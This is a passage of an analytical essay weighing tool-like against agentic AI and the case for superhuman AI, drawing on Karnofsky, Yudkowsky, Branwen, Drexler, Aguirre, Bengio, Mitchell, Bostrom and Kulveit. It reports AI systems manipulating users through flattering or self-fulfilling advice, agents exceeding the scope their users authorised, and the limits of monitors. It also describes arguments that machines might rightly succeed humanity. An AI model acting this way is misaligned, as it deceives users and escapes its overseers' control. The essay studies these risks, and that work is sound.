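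Public research funders face the problem more directly because they have to choose between projects. Acemoglu, writing in Social Europe, calls for public investment in AI that complements people, and Brynjolfsson wants benchmarks that reward systems for exceeding what people can do alone. A funder could at least test this by giving a prototype to fifty nurses and comparing their results with those of fifty nurses without it and of the system working alone. Even a good result wouldn't show how a hospital would use the system once it owned it. *The Turing Transformation* suggests instead identifying skills that earn unusually high incomes and building machines that let many more people use those skills. Officials can look up what an occupation pays, but they would still have to guess whether other people could do the parts of the job that the machine doesn't.

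Procurement avoids some of the guessing, because a public agency decides how to use the system it buys. The benefits agency could require a system that accepts new facts from officers and shows what would change its estimate. It could also make part of the payment depend on results a year later, such as the number of wrongful stops and whether officers can still decide cases without the system. The agency would not need to decide in advance whether the system counted as augmentation. But a director whose bonus depends on cutting staff would have little incentive to write such a contract.

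Antitrust action, which Acemoglu also recommends, mainly affects the last row of the clinic's table. If competition cuts the vendor's price from 65 to 15, patients, nurses and the clinic have another 50 to share. The lower price won't help the physician and may speed up her replacement, because a cheaper system appeals to more clinics. Antitrust action should therefore be seen more as a way to spread the gains from automation than to encourage augmentation.

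Workers could also have a say in how their employers use these systems. They often know which parts of a job need judgement and which are drudgery, and they can object before the employer dismisses the people who can do the work. Acemoglu proposes that workers and citizens have rights over the data that AI systems depend on. These rights would give the officers something to bargain with if the agency wanted to train a system on their past decisions. One officer's files are probably worth little, so they would have to bargain together. But existing staff don't speak for everyone. Nurses and patients would also need a say, because physicians with a veto might keep diagnosis for themselves. That would protect the physicians' incomes, but nurses would lose the new work and patients would go on paying 100.

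The main alternative to these measures is to let firms automate whatever is profitable and share the proceeds through taxes and benefits. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both doubt that the proceeds would be shared. Brynjolfsson recalls that economists supported free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, and that the winners backed out once they had gained power. Acemoglu adds that four decades of digital automation have concentrated gains at the top. This history supports their doubt, but it also weakens the case for their own proposals, since a government that can't get the winners to pay taxes may also fail to get them to change what they build. Both approaches are easier to enact while employers still need their workers, because workers can then press for the laws and resist repeal.

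## Can a very capable system remain a tool?

Public money spent on tools for nurses or benefits officers will do little good if those tools soon become agents that work without the staff. This could happen because a very capable system works badly unless it chooses its own steps, or because agents are quicker and cheaper, so firms switch to them even though the tools work well. People have argued about both possibilities since 2012, long before anyone had a system capable enough to test them.

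### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, whose researchers feared that a machine much more intelligent than people would harm everyone in pursuit of some goal. Karnofsky (2012) thought they had neglected a safer design, and gave Google Maps as an example. It plans routes better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one. He can then take that route, ignore it or change the settings.

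On his definitions, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then summarises the result for a person to read, while an agent carries out the action. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of a system that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would display both to a person, who would reject the first.

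Programmers can usually separate a calculation from what is done with the result, so Karnofsky expected very capable systems to be tools by default. He saw no reason for such a system to trick anyone, because its programmers wouldn't instruct it to get a plan carried out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that such a tool would be harder to build than the proposal makes it sound. It would need components to work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain the result. An agent needs most of these too, so much of what could go wrong in an agent could also go wrong in a tool.

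A system's recommendations can be hard to explain. If a player asks why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure a cancer, a doctor can't tell from the sequence how the protein will fold. Software can now often predict this, but then the doctor is relying on a second machine. Human review is therefore a good safeguard against a plan to kill everybody, but it is much less reliable when the reviewer can't see the plan's flaw.

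The designers could require plans that people understand, but they would still have to decide what counts as a good explanation. If they reward good outcomes, a false explanation that leads the user to act well will score highly. If they reward accurate predictions, the system may do best with predictions that come true because the user believes them. In a reader's example that Yudkowsky repeats, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

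Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain, and the engineer Eric Drexler later suggested a way to avoid some of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can train a system to give good advice without training it to get that advice accepted. Suppose a client would gain 10 from following one plan and 8 from following another. A plain description of the first persuades her half the time, while a flattering description of the second persuades her nine times in ten. If the developers reward the results she actually gets, the flattering description wins, with an expected result of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 against 0.5 × 10 = 5. If they reward the value each plan would have if she followed it, the better plan wins by 10 to 8, however the plans are described.

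This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, though it depends on correctly predicting what each plan would do and on the developers wanting honest advice. Drexler acknowledges that competition may favour systems with more appealing messages, and Claude's users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or choices.

### Why agents have an advantage

Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of advice. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's permission, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input. People notice the programs that require their input, but most code runs without it, because getting a person's advice is usually more trouble than it is worth.

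The writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The economic half of his argument starts from the fact that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Suppose a machine works on a task for 30 minutes and a person then reviews it for 30 minutes. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the task still takes 33 minutes, but without the reviewer it would take three. Removing her would have halved the time before the improvement, and now it would cut the time by more than nine tenths. The economic incentive to remove her therefore grows as the machine improves, even though she works exactly as she did before.

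Branwen's best example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and players chose among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now mostly prepare openings in advance.

Speed matters less in some work than in chess or share trading. A family can wait 33 minutes for a decision about its benefits, so the agency would remove the officer to save her salary. Branwen accepts that law and the fear of disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

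An agent can always refrain from acting and just give information, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain. But this compares only performance. A hospital might sensibly prefer a system that cannot order drugs to a slightly better one that can but has learned not to.

An agent can also learn faster, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the monthly income, somewhere between €0 and €1,000, above which families stop qualifying for a benefit. It would need something like a thousand random examples to find the limit to the nearest euro. If it can choose its examples, it can check whether a family with an income of €500 qualifies, then try €250 or €750 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so ten examples are enough. In general, the number of examples needed to get the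 error down to ε grows roughly with 1/ε when they are random, but only with log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

Branwen also points to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It reached professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players, and surpassed them by playing against itself.

These examples mix acting during training with acting in use. AlphaGo chose millions of moves while it was learning, but a player could use the finished program as an adviser. The program that asks ten questions about income doesn't stop anyone's payments by asking them. So the argument from learning gives developers good reason to let a system act in simulations and tests, but less reason to let the finished system decide. The argument is stronger when a system must keep learning from its users. For example, a lender can find out whether it refuses too many people only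 by lending to some of the people it would otherwise refuse.

Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which suggests that a system can become very capable without acting. But a model trained only to predict can still be easy to use as an agent, because the text it learns from describes people who have goals and make plans. Branwen was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, could imitate an agent.

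Users may also follow a tool's advice to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool for the best plan that uses only the resources she controls. The tool is one of those resources and may be the most effective, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. She can refuse, but then she is choosing a plan she has reason to think is worse. Despite the paper's title, this argument doesn't require the tool to want anything.

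### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler's main reply to the case for agents was that a society could have machines able to do almost any task without having one machine that pursues goals across all of them. He called this "comprehensive AI services". The best possible translation service, for example, might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but that knowledge doesn't give it any goal beyond translating the text it is given.

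One service would develop new services, so the range of tasks could keep growing. Drexler wanted to keep this development separate from use. A translation system doesn't need to redesign itself, and if it stays the same, its makers can test it thoroughly before release. They could also pool what thousands of copies encounter and use it to train the next version. This answers much of the argument from learning, because the exploring happens during development. He thought basic AI research could run fast with little human guidance, and that applications would need guidance anyway, since an architect's software is no use until somebody says what sort of building they want.

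His design is less convenient than a single assistant. A person who wants a house has to go from one service to another and decide what to do with each result, when she might prefer to hand over the whole job. Meeting that preference could turn the services into an agent. Suppose the benefits agency has separate services for searching records, estimating who lives where, writing letters and stopping payments. If the agency adds a program that keeps calling them in whatever order brings spending down, the whole arrangement is an agent, although no single part is.

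Drexler saw this danger and called for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. He also warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents. He did not object to agents with limited tasks, which he counted as one kind of service. His account has been a poor forecast in one respect, because the leading companies sell general models that customers use for everything from translation to programming. It is still an open question whether a system of separate services would have been safer.

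### High automation with high control

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 2020 framework as treating automation and human control as independent dimensions that can both be high. Shneiderman thought designers had wrongly accepted that they must choose between the two. His diagram is a square in which automation increases from left to right and human control from bottom to top. A mousetrap belongs at the bottom left, because it does little and nobody controls it while it works. A bicycle belongs at the top left. An airbag belongs at the bottom right, because it must inflate before a driver could approve it. A digital camera belongs at the top right, because it sets focus and exposure automatically but lets the photographer choose the picture, see a preview and change the settings.

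Designers who aim for the top right give up the savings from removing the person, and they have to build previews, limits and ways to undo mistakes. They keep most of the benefit of automation, so where this approach works, they give up less than they would under any other current proposal.

It works for cameras because a photographer can judge a preview at a glance. If an agent spends a week researching a drug, its supervisor may need days to judge the result. Even with all the photographer's controls, she might not know when to use them. A system can also move from the top right of the square to the bottom right without any change in its software, as happens when the agency gives the officer 400 notices a day.

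### Two properties out of three

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) distinguishes autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), and argues that nobody should build systems that combine high levels of all three. He would allow systems with high levels of only one, and would allow pairs with much more care. The first four examples in the table are his, and the next two cover the remaining pairs.

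| System | Highly autonomous | Highly general | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bot that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo | No | No | Yes |
| A clever "oracle" that only answers questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car that drives itself better than people do | Yes | No | Yes |
| An office agent that does many tasks, none very well | Yes | Yes | No |
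| What Aguirre would not build | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A system that passes this test can still be dangerous. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he compares a tool to a chainsaw and the combination he opposes to a pet tiger. He also wants people to stay closely involved in what a system does. For anything it does alone, he wants a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. A mathematical proof could provide one, for example by showing that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such things about short programs, but not yet about large neural networks.

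Aguirre admits that his rule would delay cures for some diseases, which he calls "a real cost", but he thinks researchers with good tools would eventually get most of the benefits.

The rule is hard to enforce because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add. Making a model general and capable takes enormous amounts of computing, which governments can measure. But a short program may be enough to make it autonomous, by passing its answers to other software, returning the results and prompting it for the next step. Anyone who has the oracle in the table could try this. Aguirre therefore wants governments to cap the computing used to train and run AI, a proposal that overlaps with the call to prohibit superintelligence. A cap would be easier to check than a ban on short programs, but it would also limit the oracles he wants people to have.

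### A scientist that doesn't act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system designed without autonomy. One part would devise theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would treat what people say as evidence to explain and would not learn to imitate or please them.

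If the benefits officer asked such a system whether the father lives in the family's home, it might give a probability of 0.5 that he does, 0.4 that he is staying over to care for a sick child, and 0.1 that two agencies have mixed up their records. It could add that a hospital letter would help decide between the first two, but it would not write to the hospital to request one.

So people give up having the system find things out for itself. Someone else must send the letter or run the experiment, and progress may be slower for the reason Branwen gives. A programmer could make the system part of an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and having other software carry out the answer. Keeping the model free of goals makes this less likely by accident, but someone could still do it deliberately.

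Bengio and his colleagues themselves suggested connecting it to agents as a guard. It would estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and block any action above a threshold. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A guard that catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the others will stop nine harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones, so more than 90 per cent of its blocks will be mistakes. A company that loses money with every delay will be tempted to raise the threshold, and it may not notice the extra harm for some time.

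### Stopping short of full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took a more permissive view in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They ranked systems by how much control people hand over, and opposed only the highest level. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model can choose between branches of the program, use functions that people have written, and decide whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without limits set by people in advance.

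"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" mainly argues that risks grow as people give up more control. A chatbot that invents a fact about a customer misleads one reader, but an agent with access to the company's email might send the same falsehood to everyone the customer deals with. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people checked other warning systems before acting.

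One could object that people make mistakes too, and that reviewers often make a good machine's results worse. This objection is strong if the aim is to reduce the number of errors, but weaker if the aim is to prevent the few irreversible ones. A reviewer who spoils several routine decisions may still be worth having if she stops one missile launch.

An agent kept below the top level of autonomy can't do work that must continue when nobody is available to set limits or answer questions. Users can also loosen the limits over time. A user who has approved an agent's first fifty requests may switch on automatic approval, then let it install software, then let it write its own. This is already happening to some extent in programming. Li and colleagues cite a report from Google that AI generates 75 per cent of the company's new code and engineers approve it. How much control the engineers keep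 depends on how carefully they read the code.

### What companies did in 2026

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, says companies build agents because they make business sense and users want them. It adds that engineers can't make a system a docile tool just by wishing it, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent.

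Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. But such a fast rise is hard to explain unless the company found it useful to let the system choose more of the steps. Drexler was right that AI research would become automated piece by piece, but the figure is evidence against his view that general agents had no natural role in it.

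The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Other agents had acted without authorisation earlier in the year, sometimes against outside organisations. These failures support Aguirre's and Mitchell's warnings, because a system that can only display an answer can't exceed its authority by acting on it.

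OpenAI's decision also shows that commercial pressure has limits, at least when a company's own tests reveal a serious fault. But the company held back only one agent and did not return to building tools. A company that did return to tools might lose customers to its rivals, so even a design that people can build and use safely may not survive in the market without rules that bind everyone.

### What people want to delegate

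If Branwen is right that people want agents, they should say so when asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, such as booking travel or getting support in emotional distress, and each person rated one scenario from each area. The main question was how much of the task participants would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

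People chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of the ratings, "a lot" in another 26 per cent, and "none" in 16 per cent. They were keenest to delegate travel and communication, which averaged about 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. They were least keen to delegate mental health and emotional support, which averaged 1.5, with nearly a third of the ratings at "none".

Trust in the AI predicted these choices best. A person who trusted it one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the analysis accounted for the other factors. Using AI for a task may make people want to delegate more of it, in which case demand for agents will grow as agents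 spread. Alternatively, people who like delegating may start using AI sooner.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an AI to find a time for an appointment but to ask before confirming it. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 9 per cent of the written answers that the researchers could classify included an explicit wish to keep review, approval or the final decision. Of the same answers, 66 per cent included a request for help or collaboration and 48 per cent a request for the AI to carry out the task, with some including both. People who didn't mention approval may not have thought of it, but many may not want to be asked.

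The participants were also unusually comfortable with AI, since 62 per cent had a positive attitude towards it and 88 per cent called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. They were answering about their own affairs, and someone who is happy for an agent to book his flights may feel differently about one that decides whether he keeps his benefits. Still, the survey suggests that demand for agents is strong for errands but weak for personal matters, so tools could survive in some markets without legal protection.

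### Who sets the purpose

Li and colleagues argue that people can delegate execution, routine decisions and even most checking, but must keep the authority to set and revise the purposes the system serves. They give up the idea that a person should approve each action.

They first argue that if an agent's records would look the same whether or not it had drifted from its goal, no monitor that reads only those records can always detect the drift. Detecting it reliably requires information from outside the records. A machine that checks a scientific paper's references by reading only the paper has the same problem. A reference to a real article and a convincing invention can look exactly alike on the page, so no checker, however clever, can tell them apart without searching the literature.

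They also work out how often someone should check. If each step is right with probability *p*, given that the earlier steps were right, then *L* steps in a row are all right with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. To keep this at or above a target *τ*, the number of steps between checks can be at most

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

An agent that gets 95 per cent of its steps right can take 13 steps between checks if people accept an even chance that all of them are right, but only two if they want a 90 per cent chance. For the same 90 per cent chance, it could take 10 steps at 99 per cent reliability and 105 at 99.9 per cent. More reliable agents therefore need checking less often. But this calculation leaves out how bad a mistake would be, so Li and colleagues also want a check before any serious, irreversible action.

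These arguments don't show that the outside information must come from a person, since a second machine can find an invented reference by searching a database. The case for requiring a person rests on a different premise, that the system exists to serve human purposes and someone has to be entitled to say what those purposes are. Li and colleagues limit their claim to such systems and treat who may revise a goal as a moral question. Their argument, like Yao's case for learning, won't persuade anyone who wants machines to choose the goals eventually.

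For everyone else, it is a more realistic limit to maintain than Karnofsky's. A parliament can't approve 4,000 benefits decisions a month, but it can vote each year on how to balance wrongly stopped benefits against overpayments. It could still lose that authority in practice if the system drafted a new ratio every year, with a long and persuasive report, and the members always adopted it because none of them knew enough to object. The vote would then be a formality, like the officer's signature on her four-hundredth notice of the day.

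## Should technology aim at superhuman capability?

A parliament would find it harder to keep control of a benefits system if machines understood benefits far better than its members do. But a machine that was far better than every biologist might cure diseases that no person knows how to cure. People who argue about superhuman machines often consider only one of these cases.

### Better than people at one thing

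Many opponents of superintelligence want machines that beat the best people in a single domain. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, launched a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes several signatories who welcome narrow tools. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants people to rapidly develop tools that help cure diseases, but he calls smarter-than-human machines "completely unnecessary".

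It is hard to draw a line between superintelligence and more limited AI. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", whereas Hardin's press release requires only "most". If researchers agreed on a list of 100 cognitive tasks, a system that beat the best people at 60 of them would be a superintelligence under the second definition but not the first. A company could reach 60 by adding one useful skill at a time, without deciding to build anything general.

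### Why aim higher than people

People have failed at things that matter a great deal. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and most of them die of old age or illness. Technology has helped before. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, written as head of Microsoft's AI division, credits human intelligence and invention with raising life expectancy from 30 to 75 in 250 years. He also reports that his company's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. (The doctors worked without colleagues or reference books, so the gap in a hospital would probably be smaller.)

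A diagnostic system is narrow, however, so its success is at least as good an argument for building narrow machines as for building general ones. Poverty is a less convincing example, because ignorance is only part of the cause. Governments already know that vaccines and cash payments help poor families, but many don't provide enough of either. A superintelligence could make a country much richer and still leave these families poor.

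Human ability also seems an arbitrary place to stop. People can keep only a few things in mind at once because of how their brains evolved, and nobody has shown that every disease has a cure simple enough for such brains to find. We don't limit telescopes to what the naked eye can see. Those who want a limit can reply that human ability is roughly the point beyond which people can't check what a machine proposes. That is a good reply when a machine recommends a policy whose effects will take decades to appear, but it is weaker for a drug, because a trial can show that the drug works even if nobody understands why.

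### The patient and the surgeon

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will die of the disease if he refuses. In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Let *x* be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

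(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. The figure also depends on counting 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best course is often to wait longer, but he finds that the general pattern still holds.

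The simple model compares launching now with never launching, but many supporters of a prohibition want it only until the technology is safe. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, seem to favour building it after a very long delay. So it matters to most people in the dispute what another year of waiting would gain.

### Is another year worth it?

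Suppose launching now carries a 20 per cent risk of losing everything, and a year's delay costs 1 per cent of the value of success. Launching now is worth 0.80 of a certain success. If the risk falls to *x* during the year, launching then is worth 0.99 × (1 − *x*). Waiting is better if

0.99 × (1 − *x*) > 0.80,

which means that *x* must be below 19.19 per cent. The delay pays if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

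The same reasoning applies to each further year. If safety research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year, the risk falls to 19 per cent after one year and then to 18.05, 17.15 and 16.29 per cent over the next three. Each of these cuts is just large enough to justify the wait. The fifth would be 0.81 points, less than the 0.85 needed. Under the rule, the launch would therefore come after four years, at a risk of 16.3 per cent, slightly below the 16.7 per cent risk of playing Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

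Bostrom's timing model works in much the same way, but the cost of delay comes from people who die before the launch. The best wait is

*t* = (1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the starting risk, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now and *m*₁ is the death rate after a success. Safety progress enters as *s* = −ln(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, a starting risk of 20 per cent gives these results.

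| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The waits are longest in the middle of the table, because waiting gains little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

The model's death rate is doubtful, though. Bostrom chose 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but deaths are concentrated among the old. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. His model therefore overstates deaths during a short wait about threefold. The real rate will rise as people now alive grow older, but even at 1 per cent a year, the best wait in the second row of the table grows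 from eight months to more than eight years.

### What the sums leave out

These calculations assume that a delay makes the launch safer, which it might not. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, researchers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or computers might keep improving so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, adds that a superintelligence could reduce other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so a delay leaves people exposed to them for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with these other risks.

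Future generations are a reason to wait longer. Bostrom counts only people alive today. If "everything" includes everyone who might ever live, a year's delay might lose a millionth of the value instead of a hundredth, and a cut in risk of less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point would justify it. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the best date also depends on important factors he doesn't cover.

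The sums also leave out what narrow machines could do in the meantime. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting nine and a half years does now, because the death rate over the last 45 years would be a tenth of what it is today. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely to come quickly, but supporters of superhuman medical tools hope for one, and if they are right, there is much less reason to hurry.

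Bostrom advises developers to reach superhuman capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. Developers would also decide when to launch based on their test results rather than a fixed date.

The tests in Bostrom's model are weak, however. A system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe passes each test 80 per cent of the time. If researchers think a system equally likely to carry a 10 or a 20 per cent risk, three passes in a row raise the probability of the lower risk from 50 per cent to only 59 per cent. The plan also relies on companies stopping when they have the most to lose by it. Bostrom himself says that any developer's lead is now a matter of months.

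In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown which policy is best, but a company could easily quote his 97 per cent figure without the qualifications.

### People nobody needs

Opponents of superintelligence mainly fear that people would lose control of it. Suleyman, who wants to build a version of it, writes that nobody he has met can explain how to guarantee that a constantly improving system is safe. He adds that people would have to keep such a system under control forever. Even a 1 per cent annual chance of failure would add up to about 40 per cent over 50 years.

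People might also lose control without any machine disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, people lose bargaining power at work and then influence elsewhere. A government that gets most of its revenue from data centres has less reason to please its citizens, much as some governments with oil wealth can ignore theirs. People might still vote, but choose between programmes that machines wrote, after reading news that machines selected.

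Each step toward automation could be sensible for whoever takes it. A ministry that refuses to automate provides worse services, and a firm that refuses may go bankrupt. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing the combined result of these steps would take international coordination and major changes to society.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios and points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because people who see their influence shrinking can strike or elect a government that stops the process. But they have to act while they still have influence, and each step tends to bring its benefits before its harms, so there may never be an election in which most voters want to stop.

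Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence without any single transformative advance in AI. A thousand narrow systems, each better than people at one job, could make workers as unnecessary as one general system would. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence is not enough, and campaigners who welcome superhuman tools still have to explain how people will keep their influence.

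### Achievement and consent

Superhuman machines might also deprive people of achievements that give their lives meaning. Chess is some evidence against this, since people still study and play it although computers beat everyone. But a chess player wants to play well, whereas a cancer researcher also wants to find treatments that patients would otherwise lack. If a machine could find the same drug in an afternoon, she could still do the difficult work of finding it herself, but that work would lose much of its point.

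Few people would ask patients to wait ten years for a treatment so that a researcher could discover it herself. Losing the chance to achieve something is therefore a poor reason to forbid a machine that saves lives. It is a better reason to leave people the work they value when a machine would do it only slightly better. It is also a reason not to assume that people who lose their work need only an income.

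Consent is a more serious problem, and here Bostrom's comparison with surgery counts against haste. A surgeon who performed a risky operation without the patient's consent would be committing a crime, and a company that launched a superintelligence with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone would be taking that risk for eight billion people without their consent.

Requiring everyone to agree would make any launch impossible, and a ban would also be imposed on people who didn't choose it. A woman of 80 with heart failure might accept a risk that would be terrible for her eight-year-old grandson. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. But a poor family's children may have sixty years to lose, and poverty doesn't make those years worth little to them.

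The people who run AI companies may also be willing to take more risk than everyone else should want. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who cared about their own survival should accept more. An executive of 60 who hopes to live for centuries therefore has a reason to launch earlier than is good for humanity. The objection from consent is a strong argument against letting a company decide alone, though it doesn't show that nobody should ever build a superintelligence.

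### Would successors be a loss?

A few people think it could be good for machines to replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as our "mind children" in 1988. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of methods for machines to learn from trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk that people should accept succession by AI and prepare for it. The argument is that minds and what they do matter, and neither requires a human body. On this view, if machines could understand more and live better, their taking over would be like children succeeding their parents.

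A version of the argument appears in Bostrom's earlier work. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a passage in which he supposes that pleasure is the only thing of value. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are poor at this, so it would kill us. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence spares our galaxy and converts the rest of the universe.

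The comparison with children has two difficulties. Children don't usually kill their parents, but the people whom machines replaced would lose their lives, however impressive the machines were. We also know that children have experiences, but we don't know whether a machine that writes about joy feels any, so succession might leave a universe full of activity with nobody to enjoy it.

The replacement of humanity by machines is harder to object to if it is gradual and voluntary. Suppose people freely chose over many centuries to have fewer children, and left the world to machines that they had good reason to think conscious. Nobody would have died early or lost anything against their will. Some of us would still regret the end of humanity, but it is difficult to say who would have been wronged. This is very different from what could happen if companies launched a superintelligence in the next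 few years.

### Is the goal badly framed?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that much of this debate starts from the mistake of ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence and asking when machines will surpass people. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people have long owed mostly to technology. On this view, we should compare a machine with people who have good tools, including other machines, rather than with people who have only basic ones.

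They also think that a more capable machine gains power only if people give it power, and that firms and governments adopt new technology slowly. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, much as machine operators replaced manual workers in factories. So they would rather prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse than try to prevent superintelligence.

Whether a system is "superhuman" depends on what it is compared with. A drug-discovery system might beat any single chemist but lose to a laboratory of fifty chemists who use last year's system. Aiming to beat a single chemist would then be a strange goal, and patients would care more about whether the new system improves the laboratory's results.

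The underlying worry remains despite this objection. If people often make a good machine's decisions worse by overruling it, employers will be tempted to give it more power, and the new jobs controlling AI may amount to signing 400 notices a day. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but they still have to decide how. Parliaments can ask whether people are able to stop a machine even if nobody can say exactly when it becomes superhuman.

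### Superhuman and subordinate

Suleyman wants superhuman AI that stays under human control, which he calls "humanist superintelligence". He describes it as "a subordinate, controllable AI" that works on particular problems, tends to stay within one domain and has limited autonomy. His examples include medical diagnosis and clean energy research.

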